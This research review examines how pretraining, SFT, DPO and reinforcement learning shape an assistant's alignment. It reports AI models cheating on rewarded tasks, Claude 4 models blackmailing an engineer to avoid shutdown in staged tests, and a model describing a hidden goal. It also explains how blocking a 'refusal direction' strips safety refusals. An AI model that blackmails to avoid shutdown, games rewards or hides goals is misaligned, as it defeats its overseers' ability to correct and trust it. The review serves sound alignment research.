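RLHF on ordinary chat prompts only partly fixed this. The model behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved in agent tasks, where it uses tools and acts over many steps. Using a wider range of RLHF prompts worked better, and so did preventing the cheating. The researchers also tried telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated almost all the time, but misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. The same rewarded act can therefore generalise differently depending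 on how the prompt describes it.

The study shows what reinforcement learning can do in environments chosen for their flaws when the model has already learned how to exploit them. It does not measure how much of any released model's behaviour arose this way. Google DeepMind's SFT-only models cheated on the timing task about as often as the production versions, so Gemini's own reinforcement learning seems to have had no comparable effect on that task. However, Gemini's SFT data may have included answers from a model that had learned such behaviour from rewards.

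In staged tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic considered rewards as a possible cause and rejected that explanation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether safety training had accidentally encouraged the blackmail, whether it had spread from other training, or whether safety training had failed to cover such situations. They now attribute it largely to the gap in safety training. Nearly all the safety data was chat without tools, and in an unfamiliar agent task the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining about AI characters in dramatic stories. In a related sabotage test, the model misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

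Part of their evidence is that improvements made before reinforcement learning persisted through it, and that behaviour improved further during that stage. But the environments in this experiment targeted harmlessness. The result makes it unlikely that safety rewards caused the blackmail, but it is weaker evidence about rewards for coding or other agent work.

Their SFT experiments also show that a correct action alone may teach little. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios much like the tests, keeping only answers in which the model behaved well, and misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when they prompted the model writing the answers to reason about its values, then removed that prompt before training. As in the Gemini experiments, removing bad examples helped much less than obtaining better answers.

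Reinforcement learning also helped once its prompts were more varied. Adding tool definitions and more complex system prompts to the chat environments reduced misbehaviour faster, even though the model never needed the tools. This fits the earlier finding that chat-only RLHF did not fix misbehaviour in agent tasks. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

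## Experiments that change the pretraining data

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude's blackmail came partly from fiction about AI in its pretraining data. Since that fiction can't be taken out of a finished model, the direct test is to pretrain several models on datasets that differ only in their content about AI, then give them all the same post-training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four 6.9-billion-parameter models.

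### Documents about well-behaved AIs

The researchers trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One model got these data unchanged. For another, they used lists of terms to remove text about AI and about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000. This took out about 9% of the pretraining data, which they replaced by repeating some of the rest. The remaining two models got the unchanged data plus about 1% synthetic documents, including mock research papers, news articles and science fiction. In one model's documents, AIs facing high-stakes decisions behaved well, and in the other's they behaved badly. Each document also explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

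Each of the test's 4,174 questions describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the model's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and similar sources on AI safety, and the synthetic documents covered the same situations. It wrote the other 1,503 from textbooks, and no synthetic documents covered those situations. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

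| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Documents about well-behaved AIs had by far the largest effect, which extended to the textbook questions. Removing text about AI helped less. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen almost no examples of AIs facing a harmful option has little to guide its behaviour, whereas their documents show an AI considering that option and rejecting it.

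Guessing would produce 50% misaligned choices, so the model with unchanged data had almost no preference on the article questions. Documents about bad behaviour removed that slight preference but did not make the model favour the harmful option. The experiment is much better evidence that good examples help than that ordinary writing about AI makes models dangerous.

### The same models after SFT and DPO

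Tice and colleagues then put all four models through SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 comparisons, following the Olmo 3 recipe. With a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with unchanged pretraining data made the misaligned choice on 34% of article questions, compared with 9% for the model pretrained on documents about well-behaved AIs. Post-training and the prompt together lowered the first model's rate by 11 points, while the documents alone had lowered the rate by 36.

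However, this comparison is unfair to post-training. The safety examples in the Olmo 3 data mostly concern users who want something harmful, such as toxic text or dangerous instructions, while the test measures whether the AI itself would deceive people or seek power. SFT on such dilemmas might have closed much of the gap, but nobody tested this on these models.

Tice and colleagues suggest that the mismatch may also explain why post-training slightly raised the rate of misaligned choices in the best model. They saw the same small increase in several other settings. It is harder to explain why, after post-training, the model pretrained on text about badly behaved AIs made fewer misaligned choices than the untreated model, with or without the system prompt. Perhaps a model that has learned to represent a bad behaviour clearly is easier to train out of it. If so, a base model's score can be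 a poor guide to how the finished assistant will behave.

The timing of the documents had a fairly small effect. In further runs, the researchers held back the documents until midtraining, or until a final phase of 1 billion tokens, half of them synthetic. After post-training, the model that saw the documents throughout pretraining made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model that saw them only in the final phase, which used about a tenth as much synthetic text. However, some models that got the bad examples late stayed worse after post-training, unlike the one that got them throughout.

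Adding the documents lowered the average score on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 points. Each pretraining run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, so the researchers trained only one model per condition and could not measure how much results vary between runs. Such variation is unlikely to explain the drop from 45% to 9%, but it could explain the small and surprising differences after post-training.

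### OpenAI's test on a larger model

The models in that study were too weak for agent tasks, and their post-training included no reinforcement learning. In March 2026, OpenAI published *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which covers both. The researchers took a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI had released in 2025, and trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs (roughly 340 million tokens). Another copy got the same number of documents about badly behaved AIs, and a third got none. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. They left out safety training so that it could not hide or add to the effect of the documents.

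On the original two-choice questions, the model trained on good examples did best and the one trained on bad examples did worst, as expected, although the gaps were smaller than in the original study and all three models scored much higher. Good and bad examples gave similar results on five of seven chat tests, which covered deception, compliance with OpenAI's published rules and a blackmail scenario, among other things. On the other two, the model trained on good examples did better on blackmail, and the one trained on bad examples did better on concern for human well-being. In agent tasks, such as coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

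In the chat tests, models trained on either set of documents did at least as well as models trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that the documents made AI misbehaviour more prominent to the model, whether the AIs in them behaved well or badly, and that this might help it learn good conduct during reinforcement learning. Alternatively, the documents may have made the models better at recognising a test.

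Tice interpreted these results more favourably. The effect on the original questions persisted through heavy reinforcement learning, and the documents improved chat behaviour and scores on some of the agent tests closest to their subject. The dataset took only about three days to make, so a better one might have a larger effect. But Tice accepted that most of the effect seemed to come from making the relevant concepts prominent rather than from giving the assistant a good character.

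### Why the results differ

The two studies' results agree on the questions that both used but differ on how far the effect extends. Several parts of the design could explain this difference. The table also includes experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, who trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's written account of the character it wants Claude to have) and on stories about admirable AIs.

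| Study | When the documents enter | Later training | Tests | Effect of good examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Throughout pretraining, or near its end | SFT and DPO, with some safety data | Two-choice questions | Large |
| OpenAI | After pretraining | SFT and reinforcement learning on reasoning, no safety data | The same questions, chat and agent tasks | Clear on the questions, mostly absent elsewhere |
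| Kutasov and colleagues | After pretraining | SFT, then in some runs reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Staged agent dilemmas and questions about values | Large |

The amount and timing of the documents are unlikely to be the main reason. Tice and colleagues found that adding 500 million tokens late in training worked nearly as well as adding documents from the start, and OpenAI used 340 million, which is not far below that. A larger model might need more, though.

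The tests probably matter more. Tice and colleagues trained models on descriptions of AIs choosing between two actions and then tested them on the same kind of choice. Even the textbook questions, which were new in content, kept that form. But distance from the training data cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's documents cut the rate of blackmail by agents from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Those documents described the character of one named assistant and the reasons for its conduct, while OpenAI's described many fictional AIs, so models may have been more likely to generalise from Anthropic's documents to their own behaviour.

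The later training differed too. The effect Anthropic found persisted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmlessness, which encourages the same kind of behaviour as the documents. OpenAI rewarded correct answers to reasoning problems unrelated to how an AI should treat people. To separate these explanations, someone would have to train a model on the same documents, then apply each kind of reinforcement learning to a separate copy.

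Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports intermediate results from Gemini 3 Flash. Training on documents that describe Gemini's desired traits improved scores on most of four safety tests that were unlike the training data, and SFT on chat examples showing the traits improved scores on all four. Training on the documents was much better than SFT at getting the model to name the traits when asked about its values. But early versions of the model could name the traits without reliably acting on them in conversation, and the team spent many weeks on midtraining before it worked at all.

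### How later training overrides the documents

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) looked for the conditions under which such documents stop working. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. The dispatcher can follow a charter that shares out the work fairly, with no rule about cost, or it can pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about one kind of dispatcher or the other. After ordinary SFT, they trained it on 8,192 example assignments in which the cheapest crew was also the right choice under the charter.

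On new cases where the motives conflicted, the model followed the one its documents described, choosing by the charter 90% of the time or by cost 92% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. Charter choices fell from 90% to 13%, and cost choices from 92% to 46%. In ordinary chat, the model that now mostly ignored the charter still described and endorsed it about as often as before, so a developer who only asked it about its principles would not have noticed the change.

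The documents also only partly made up for clauses that SFT left out. When SFT demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses, the model learned those five with or without the documents. Its compliance with the other two rose from 19% without the documents to 53% with them. The rise was smaller when the documents described those two clauses but didn't show anyone applying them. For Gemma 3 27B, compliance rose only from 26% to 37%.

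The effect also depended on the method of later training. In a Gemma 4 model, the documents raised charter choices by 34 points when followed by SFT on the ambiguous assignments, but by only 8 when followed by reinforcement learning on the same task, with the model answering without reasoning. With reasoning turned on, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. This supports the idea that reinforcement learning contributed to OpenAI's weak results. It also fits the view that post-training overrides pretraining when it gives clear evidence about the behaviour in question, and that pretraining shapes behaviour otherwise. But most of these results come from a single run in a simple invented setting, and Baines and colleagues expect that leading developers have better methods.

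### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic propose a general account of how the two stages interact. They argue that a base model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, because predicting text requires it. To continue a story or a forum thread, a model must represent what the people in it want and believe. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, which is the one users mainly interact with. The researchers don't claim the basic idea as their own, since others had discussed it for years.

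The formal version of the persona selection model treats pretraining as supplying a probability distribution over characters the Assistant might be. Each training example is evidence, and characters likely to give that answer become more probable. For two candidate characters A and B, this is Bayes' rule:

new odds of A over B = old odds × P(answer | prompt, A) / P(answer | prompt, B)

Telling a model during training that cheating is acceptable keeps it from misbehaving elsewhere. Marks and colleagues explain this by how training examples change the odds that the Assistant is malicious. Suppose the odds that it is malicious rather than helpful start at 1 to 10,000, and that a malicious character is three times as likely to write code with a hidden security flaw. Ten such examples multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, making the malicious character about six times as probable as the helpful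 one. If the user had asked for flawed code, both characters would be equally likely to write it, so the odds would not change.

Most of their evidence concerns training that generalises in unexpected ways. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code have expressed a wish to harm humans. A model fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, including answering that the United States had 38 states. Another model was trained on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but saw no examples of it doing so. It responded in German when told to be Pangolin. These results all make sense if training changes the model's estimate of who is speaking.

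Other evidence comes from behaviour that no developer would reward. Claude has referred to "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar. When researchers started a response for Claude Opus 4 with a thought about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues find it very unlikely that post-training encouraged that goal, and think the model took it from AI characters in its pretraining data.

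The account explains some of the pretraining experiments better than others. Documents about admirable AIs should raise the starting odds of a good Assistant, as Tice and colleagues found. In the dispatch experiment, examples that fit both motives leave the odds unchanged, so the documents determine which motive the model learns. If each of the 164 conflicting examples were even 10% more likely under the other motive, together they would multiply its odds by about six million, easily overturning odds of nine to one. The behaviour did shift sharply, but the model trained on documents about cost still chose by cost 46% of the time, more often than this calculation implies, so fine-tuning evidently resembles Bayesian updating only loosely.

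Documents about badly behaved AIs have mixed effects. Marks and colleagues cite the study by Tice and colleagues as showing that such documents make the finished assistant worse. That holds for some of the models that got them late, but the model that got them throughout pretraining ended up better than the untreated one. OpenAI also found that good and bad examples often had similar effects. Persona selection could explain these results if bad examples help a model tell the good character from the bad, but it would then be compatible with either outcome, so neither would give it much support.

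### Doubts about how complete the account is

Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant's character explains everything an AI assistant does. They accept that post-training can teach new abilities, such as the syntax for calling tools. They are less sure whether it can also produce goals that belong to no character. At one extreme, the network would have its own goals and play the Assistant only to achieve them. At the other, it would be like an operating system that runs a simulation and has no goals. In between, training might produce a simple mechanism that switches between characters. For example, if a developer rewarded keeping users engaged, the network might learn to pick whichever character kept a user engaged, though no character had that goal.

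An experiment by Marks and colleagues shows that post-training affects more than the Assistant's own lines. They wrote a user's message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 a pleasant task if a coin landed heads and a harmful one if it landed tails, stopped just before the result, and had the model continue the user's text. The model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the experiment, the post-trained model generally favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model usually gave each side about 50%. The Assistant's preferences may have influenced text outside its own lines, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own. Marks and colleagues do not think such observations establish which explanation is right.

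Marks and colleagues also think the account could become less accurate as reinforcement learning grows. Networks that start from random weights have learned to play Go at a superhuman level with no human examples, so reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any characters to draw on. Reusing a character from pretraining is probably the easier solution while the rewarded behaviour is something a helpful person might do, but that may change as the tasks move further from anything in human text. Marks and colleagues had not noticed the account becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

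### Reinforcement learning and patterns from pretraining

A small experiment on mathematics shows how reinforcement learning can select from what a model learned in pretraining. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on mathematical text and up to three sets of worked solutions. Language models had written all three sets, two as code in different styles and one in ordinary prose. Each style was easy to recognise, so the researchers could tell which set a model's later solutions resembled. They then applied reinforcement learning directly to the base models, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer to a grade-school problem and 0 otherwise.

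The models settled on one style and nearly abandoned the others, usually within one pass through the problems. Accuracy improved most during the same period. The models usually settled on the style in which the base model was most accurate, but not always. One 150M model began with 28% of its solutions in the style of a dataset called TinyGSM and 62% in that of OpenMathInstruct1, and it switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM style. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the base model began with a similar mix but switched to the OpenMathInstruct1 style during reinforcement learning. That style was less accurate from the start, and the final model was worse.

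The reward alone does not explain this collapse. With a reward of 1 or 0, the formula for the optimal model keeps all correct answers to a problem in their original proportions, however small β becomes. Suppose 30% of the TinyGSM solutions and 15% of the others were correct. The ratio of correct answers would then be 0.28 × 0.30 to 0.62 × 0.15, or 0.084 to 0.093, so the optimal model would use both styles almost equally. But the algorithm reinforces the answers it samples, so a style that becomes more common early in training supplies more of the later samples and is reinforced further. Small differences in pretraining can therefore determine which style dominates, in a way that cannot be predicted from the reward or the base model's initial behaviour.

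The style that reinforcement learning selected also depended on model size. After pretraining on all three sets, the 150M model ended up using TinyGSM's code, while the 1B model ended up using prose, which had been its least common style. Reinforcement learning did more than select a style, since it also raised the accuracy of a model pretrained on TinyGSM alone, which had only one style. These are tiny models with no SFT between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and a solution style is much simpler than a character.

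### Reversion towards pretraining behaviour

If pretraining has such a lasting influence, further training might undo post-training more easily than it undoes pretraining. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this elasticity. It distinguishes resistance, the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original behaviour, from rebound, in which a more thoroughly aligned model returns to that behaviour faster when later trained against its alignment.

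Their argument treats a language model as a program that compresses its training data. A model of limited size cannot compress everything perfectly, and it saves the most space by fitting the largest dataset well. When a small amount of new data arrives, the fit to each older dataset gets worse in inverse proportion to its size:

loss of fit to the alignment data ≈ k × loss of fit to the pretraining data

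Here k is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data, and the relation holds only up to a constant factor. Tice and colleagues used 550 billion tokens for base training and about 4 billion for SFT, so k is about 140 in their study. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

They report that performance drops quickly under such fine-tuning, then levels off near the pretrained model's behaviour, and that the effect is stronger in larger models and with more pretraining data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises two of the supporting experiments. In one, training an aligned model back towards its earlier behaviour produced a lower loss than training it forwards. In the other, models aligned on more data started out better but deteriorated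 faster when fine-tuned on bad examples. The faster decline is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that starts higher and ends at the same level has to fall further.

The theory also leaves out the order of training. It assumes that a model fits all its data at once, but real training is sequential, and recent data can have more influence. Tice and colleagues got nearly the same result with a tenth as many synthetic tokens by adding them late, and 164 examples at the end of training outweighed 190 million tokens of documents about the charter. Token count is therefore a poor measure of how strongly a dataset constrains a model.

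A model that loses its alignment also does not always return to its base model's behaviour. After Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-2 chat model on harmless data about its identity, it gave harmful answers more often than its base model did. It had lost its refusals but kept the ability to answer questions, which post-training had improved.

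## What each stage changes inside the network

A model can stop giving an answer without losing the ability to give it, and its text alone may not show whether the ability is gone. Researchers therefore also compare the model's weights and activations before and after a training stage. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular text, and each layer outputs a list of them for every token.

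Comparing weights requires only the two checkpoints. One common measure is the share of weights that changed, and another is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. To compare activations, researchers run the models from before and after a training stage on the same text. They often look for a direction, a fixed pattern that is stronger when the text involves some concept, such as harm. If the pattern exists before a stage, that stage did not create it. Finding the pattern does not show that the model uses it, so researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

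### A direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations just before the answer began. The candidate direction was the difference between two averages:

r = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless ones

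They calculated r for every layer and several token positions, then kept the version that affected refusal most while disturbing other behaviour least. Adding it to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Blocking the direction greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests, so refusal in these models depends on it.

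Arditi and colleagues classify the Qwen and Yi models as aligned by fine-tuning, and the Gemma and Llama models as aligned by preference optimization. They found a refusal direction in all four families, so the direction doesn't seem to require preference optimization. The families differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show whether preference optimization strengthens it.

They then ran four of the chat models and their base versions on harmful and harmless instructions. Activations in the base models, too, were much more similar to r when the instruction was harmful. Arditi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning takes a feature already in the base model and connects it to a new response. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that a new output layer alone could make Llama 2 refuse blunt harmful requests.

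The base-model result is stronger evidence that base models represent harm than that they represent refusal. Since r is a difference between harmful and harmless instructions, any model that represents their subject matter might separate the two along r. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that r could represent "harm" or "danger". A base model can have this feature and still continue a harmful request as ordinary text. The model seems to learn the distinction during pretraining and acquire the tendency to act on it during post-training.

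### The first few tokens of an answer

The new response may need to differ from the old one only at the start. Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that aligned models differ from their base models mainly in the first few tokens of an answer, which researchers often call shallow safety alignment (cited in Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*). Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared tokens.

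The training objectives help explain it. Like the SFT loss, the log-ratio in the KL penalty is a sum over the tokens of the answer. Suppose the reference model gives "Sorry" a chance of one in 100,000 after a harmful request, and the trained model makes it nearly certain. That token contributes 11.5 to the sum. After "Sorry", the reference model can continue the refusal almost as well as the trained one. If each of the next 39 tokens contributes 0.05, they add about 2, so the first token accounts for 85% of the total.

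The SFT loss is similarly concentrated in a few tokens, so we would expect either stage to produce a shallow change, and finding one does not show which stage caused it.

### How DPO reduces toxic text

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the weights that produce toxic text and checked how DPO affected them. They used GPT-2 medium, a base model with 355 million parameters, and pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. DPO lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208.

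Much of a transformer's computation takes place in MLP blocks, which are layers of neurons. Each neuron has one list of weights, k, that determines when it responds and another, v, that determines what it adds to the activations. For an incoming activation x, the output is a sum over neurons:

MLP(x) = Σ m v, with m = f(k · x)

Here f is a fixed function and m is the strength of the neuron's response. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the activations, then searched for neurons whose v pointed in the same direction as the classifier's weights. Many of these neurons promoted swear words or insults.

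DPO left the toxic neurons almost unchanged. Throughout the network, the cosine similarity between the old and new weights was above 0.99. However, the toxic neurons responded less strongly because many small changes in earlier layers had shifted their input away from the values that triggered them. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypassed the ability to write toxic text without removing it.

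Such small changes can still have a large effect on the output. Suppose a token's score is the sum of 4,096 products of a weight and an activation. Each activation is 1 or −1, and each weight is 0.05 or −0.05, with a sign unrelated to that of its activation. Moving every weight by 0.0034 towards the sign of its activation raises the score by 13.9, which multiplies the token's odds by about a million. The cosine similarity between the old and new weights is still 0.998. Training tends to make such coordinated changes, so a high cosine similarity doesn't show that behaviour has barely changed.

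Yang and colleagues agree that DPO changes the weights very little, but dispute how much the toxic neurons matter. They repeated the experiment on GPT-2 medium and three larger models. In each base model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to the average activations they had after DPO and changed nothing else. If DPO worked mainly by lowering these neurons' activations, this should have reproduced most of DPO's effect.

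| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Share of the drop from 256 toxic neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. About half of the neurons moved the activations away from toxicity and the other half moved them towards it, with a net reduction. Copying the activations of all the toxicity-reducing neurons lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and achieved 85% of DPO's reduction in Llama and 94% in Gemma. This supports the idea of a bypass, but one spread much more widely than Lee and colleagues suggested.

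Safety training that bypasses an ability without removing it is fragile, because the ability remains in the network.

Both studies applied DPO directly to base models, so neither shows what DPO adds after SFT. They also used pairs of responses designed to differ in toxicity, whereas the responses in ordinary preference pairs differ in many qualities at once.

### SFT and DPO on the same safety data

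Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, compared the two methods more directly. They trained separate copies of one instruction-tuned model for safety, using either SFT, DPO, or unlearning, which also lowers the probability of unsafe answers.

The model was a small transformer trained on an artificial language. Each request combined an operation with the material to apply it to, and only some combinations were unsafe, just as "design" is harmless with "cycle" but not with "bomb". The model therefore couldn't identify an unsafe request from the operation or the material alone. The correct response to an unsafe request was a special blank token, which represented a refusal.

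Jain and colleagues then examined the change in the first weight matrix of an MLP block:

ΔW = W after safety training − W before

The new matrix turns an input x into Wx + ΔWx. For safe requests, ΔWx was close to zero. For unsafe requests it was larger, and it pointed mostly in directions that the original matrix hardly produced. This pushed the activations for unsafe requests into a separate cluster, where a single direction accounted for about 62% of the variation by one measure, compared with 12% for safe requests. This resembles the single refusal direction in chat models.

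SFT, DPO and unlearning all separated safe from unsafe requests, but SFT did so less strongly. In this setting, SFT seems to have learned a weaker version of a similar change, so DPO's stronger separation need not mean that comparisons teach a different mechanism. A higher learning rate also increased the separation. When Jain and colleagues extended the SFT model's weight change further in the same direction, using W + αΔW with α above 1, the model became substantially safer without getting worse at safe requests.

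They found similar clusters in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B by comparing the base models with the finished chat models. This makes it more likely that the clusters describe real assistants. But the chat models had been through several training stages, so the evidence for a difference between SFT and DPO still comes from the artificial language.

### How many weights each stage changes

For full-sized models, the most direct comparison of the two stages counts the weights each one changed. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which groups DPO with reinforcement learning, did this with public checkpoints. DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in Tülu 3 8B and 95.2% in the 70B version. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged in the models the paper examined.

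DPO changed a small share of weights in nearly every matrix. To test whether these weights accounted for DPO's effect, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a DPO run and updated only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting model was nearly identical to the original DPO model and scored slightly higher on average across five tests. The changed weights are still numerous, since 18.6% of an 8-billion-parameter model is about 1.5 billion weights.

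The difference between SFT and DPO depended mainly on the data. Mukherjee and colleagues trained on text close to what the model would already write and on less familiar text, then compared the results.

| Model | Method | Training text | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | SFT on the model's own selected answers | Familiar | 91.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | Unfamiliar | 6.8% |
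| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO after SFT | Familiar | 81.4% |
| Zephyr 7B | DPO | Unfamiliar | 7.7% |

SFT can therefore change few weights and DPO can change most of them. In the usual order, SFT moves the model towards assistant text, so preference optimization starts from a model that already gives that text high probability. This partly explains why the second stage changes few weights. Lee and colleagues had suggested that the KL penalty keeps weight changes small, but removing it from a reinforcement learning run only lowered the share of unchanged weights from 69.8% to 68.8%.

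In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later questioned how Mukherjee and colleagues had counted unchanged weights. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues point out that a fixed threshold is unreliable for weights stored in bfloat16, a commonly used 16-bit format with two or three significant digits, because the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the weight. With a threshold that scales with the weight, they found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards still left more weights unchanged (36% to 92%) than SFT did (0.6% to 18.8%). For recent models, however, the unchanged share after reinforcement learning was often lower than Mukherjee and colleagues had reported.

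Many of the "unchanged" weights had received updates too small to alter their stored values. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that in each step of reinforcement learning about 99% of weights received a non-zero training signal, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value. An update normally has to exceed about 1/256 of a weight's size to change the stored value. For a weight of 0.05, that is about 0.0002. A typical update at the learning rate they used is about 0.000003, so it would take about 65 such updates in the same direction to change the stored value.

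Most of the apparent sparsity disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate. Miahi and Belilovsky report that Shenfeld and colleagues found it also disappears when training uses 32-bit numbers throughout. Developers usually choose lower learning rates for reinforcement learning than for SFT, so that choice may explain some of the contrast between the stages.

Rounding is only part of the explanation. Training software usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which small updates can accumulate. Zhu and colleagues found that five reinforcement learning runs from the same starting model tended to change the same weights, even though they used different data and algorithms. In one layer, about 58% of the weights that either of two runs changed were changed by both, compared with about 44% expected by chance. The starting model therefore influences where reinforcement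 learning makes visible changes. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) confirms that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards changes fewer stored weights than SFT, and finds that the number grows as training continues.

These later studies mostly concern rewards for correct answers, so they challenge how Mukherjee and colleagues measured change more than their DPO results. In any case, counting changed weights is a poor way to compare how much each stage contributes to behaviour, because the count treats small and large adjustments alike and is only an indirect guide to what the model does.

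### When activations look unchanged

Similar activations can be as misleading as similar weights. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) applied further SFT to copies of Gemma 3 1B, each on one of four tasks, then compared their activations with the original model's. It also used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that express an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The dictionary had 262,144 features and came from the original model. The table gives cosine similarities for a late layer at the end of training.

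| SFT task | Activations | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Grade-school maths | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The activations look nearly the same, but the features differ considerably. Part of the reason is that two activations of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.96 still differ by a vector 28% as long as either one. The dictionary also sets a feature to zero below a threshold, so a moderate shift in the activations can switch features on or off.

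Researchers had fitted the dictionary to the original model, so it may describe the altered activations less well, which may account for some of the apparent change. Chopra also reports that safety training affects early layers more than the other tasks do, although safety training, like the other tasks, reduced feature similarity most in the late layer.

The study provides little evidence about the step from base model to assistant, because the original model was already instruction-tuned. It also has no preference optimization stage. The Olmo 3 checkpoints would allow a more direct test. Researchers could copy selected activations from the DPO model into the SFT model while both process the same requests, then measure how much of DPO's effect on refusal or helpfulness this reproduces.

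## What the answer means for safety work

To improve an assistant's behaviour, a developer can change the text the base model learns from, the answers the assistant is trained to imitate or the rewards it receives. Which change deserves the most effort depends on the behaviour's source. Leading developers now appear to spend most of their computing power on post-training, but most published experiments used models trained with little reinforcement learning.

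### Choosing the answers and the teacher

If SFT determines how an assistant behaves, developers can influence that behaviour most by choosing who writes the SFT answers. The strongest evidence for this view comes from Gemini, where versions trained only through SFT matched the production models on safety tests, and training on another model's answers to the same prompts removed two unwanted traits. In that case, a team with a month to work would do better to improve the SFT data before refining a reward model. SFT is also easy to use for rare situations, because a developer can write the right response directly.

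Anthropic seems to have used something like this for Claude's character. In late 2025, Claude models began describing a "soul document", a long account of who Claude should be and why, which Anthropic had never announced. Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training* says the company then confirmed that it had used supervised training to make the models adhere to it. "Supervised training" could mean SFT on example answers or next-token training on documents, so the case fits the pretraining view almost as well.

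The main objection is that a trait a model learns through SFT may have originated in its teacher's reinforcement learning, which most teacher models have been through. A developer who neglected its reward models because SFT looked decisive would also be neglecting the training of its next teacher model.

Reading SFT data is also not enough to audit it, since filtering out bad examples failed for Gemini. A better audit would test the teacher directly, then train a student on a sample of the teacher's answers and test the student. In the Gemini experiments, 10,000 prompts were enough to pass on a trait.

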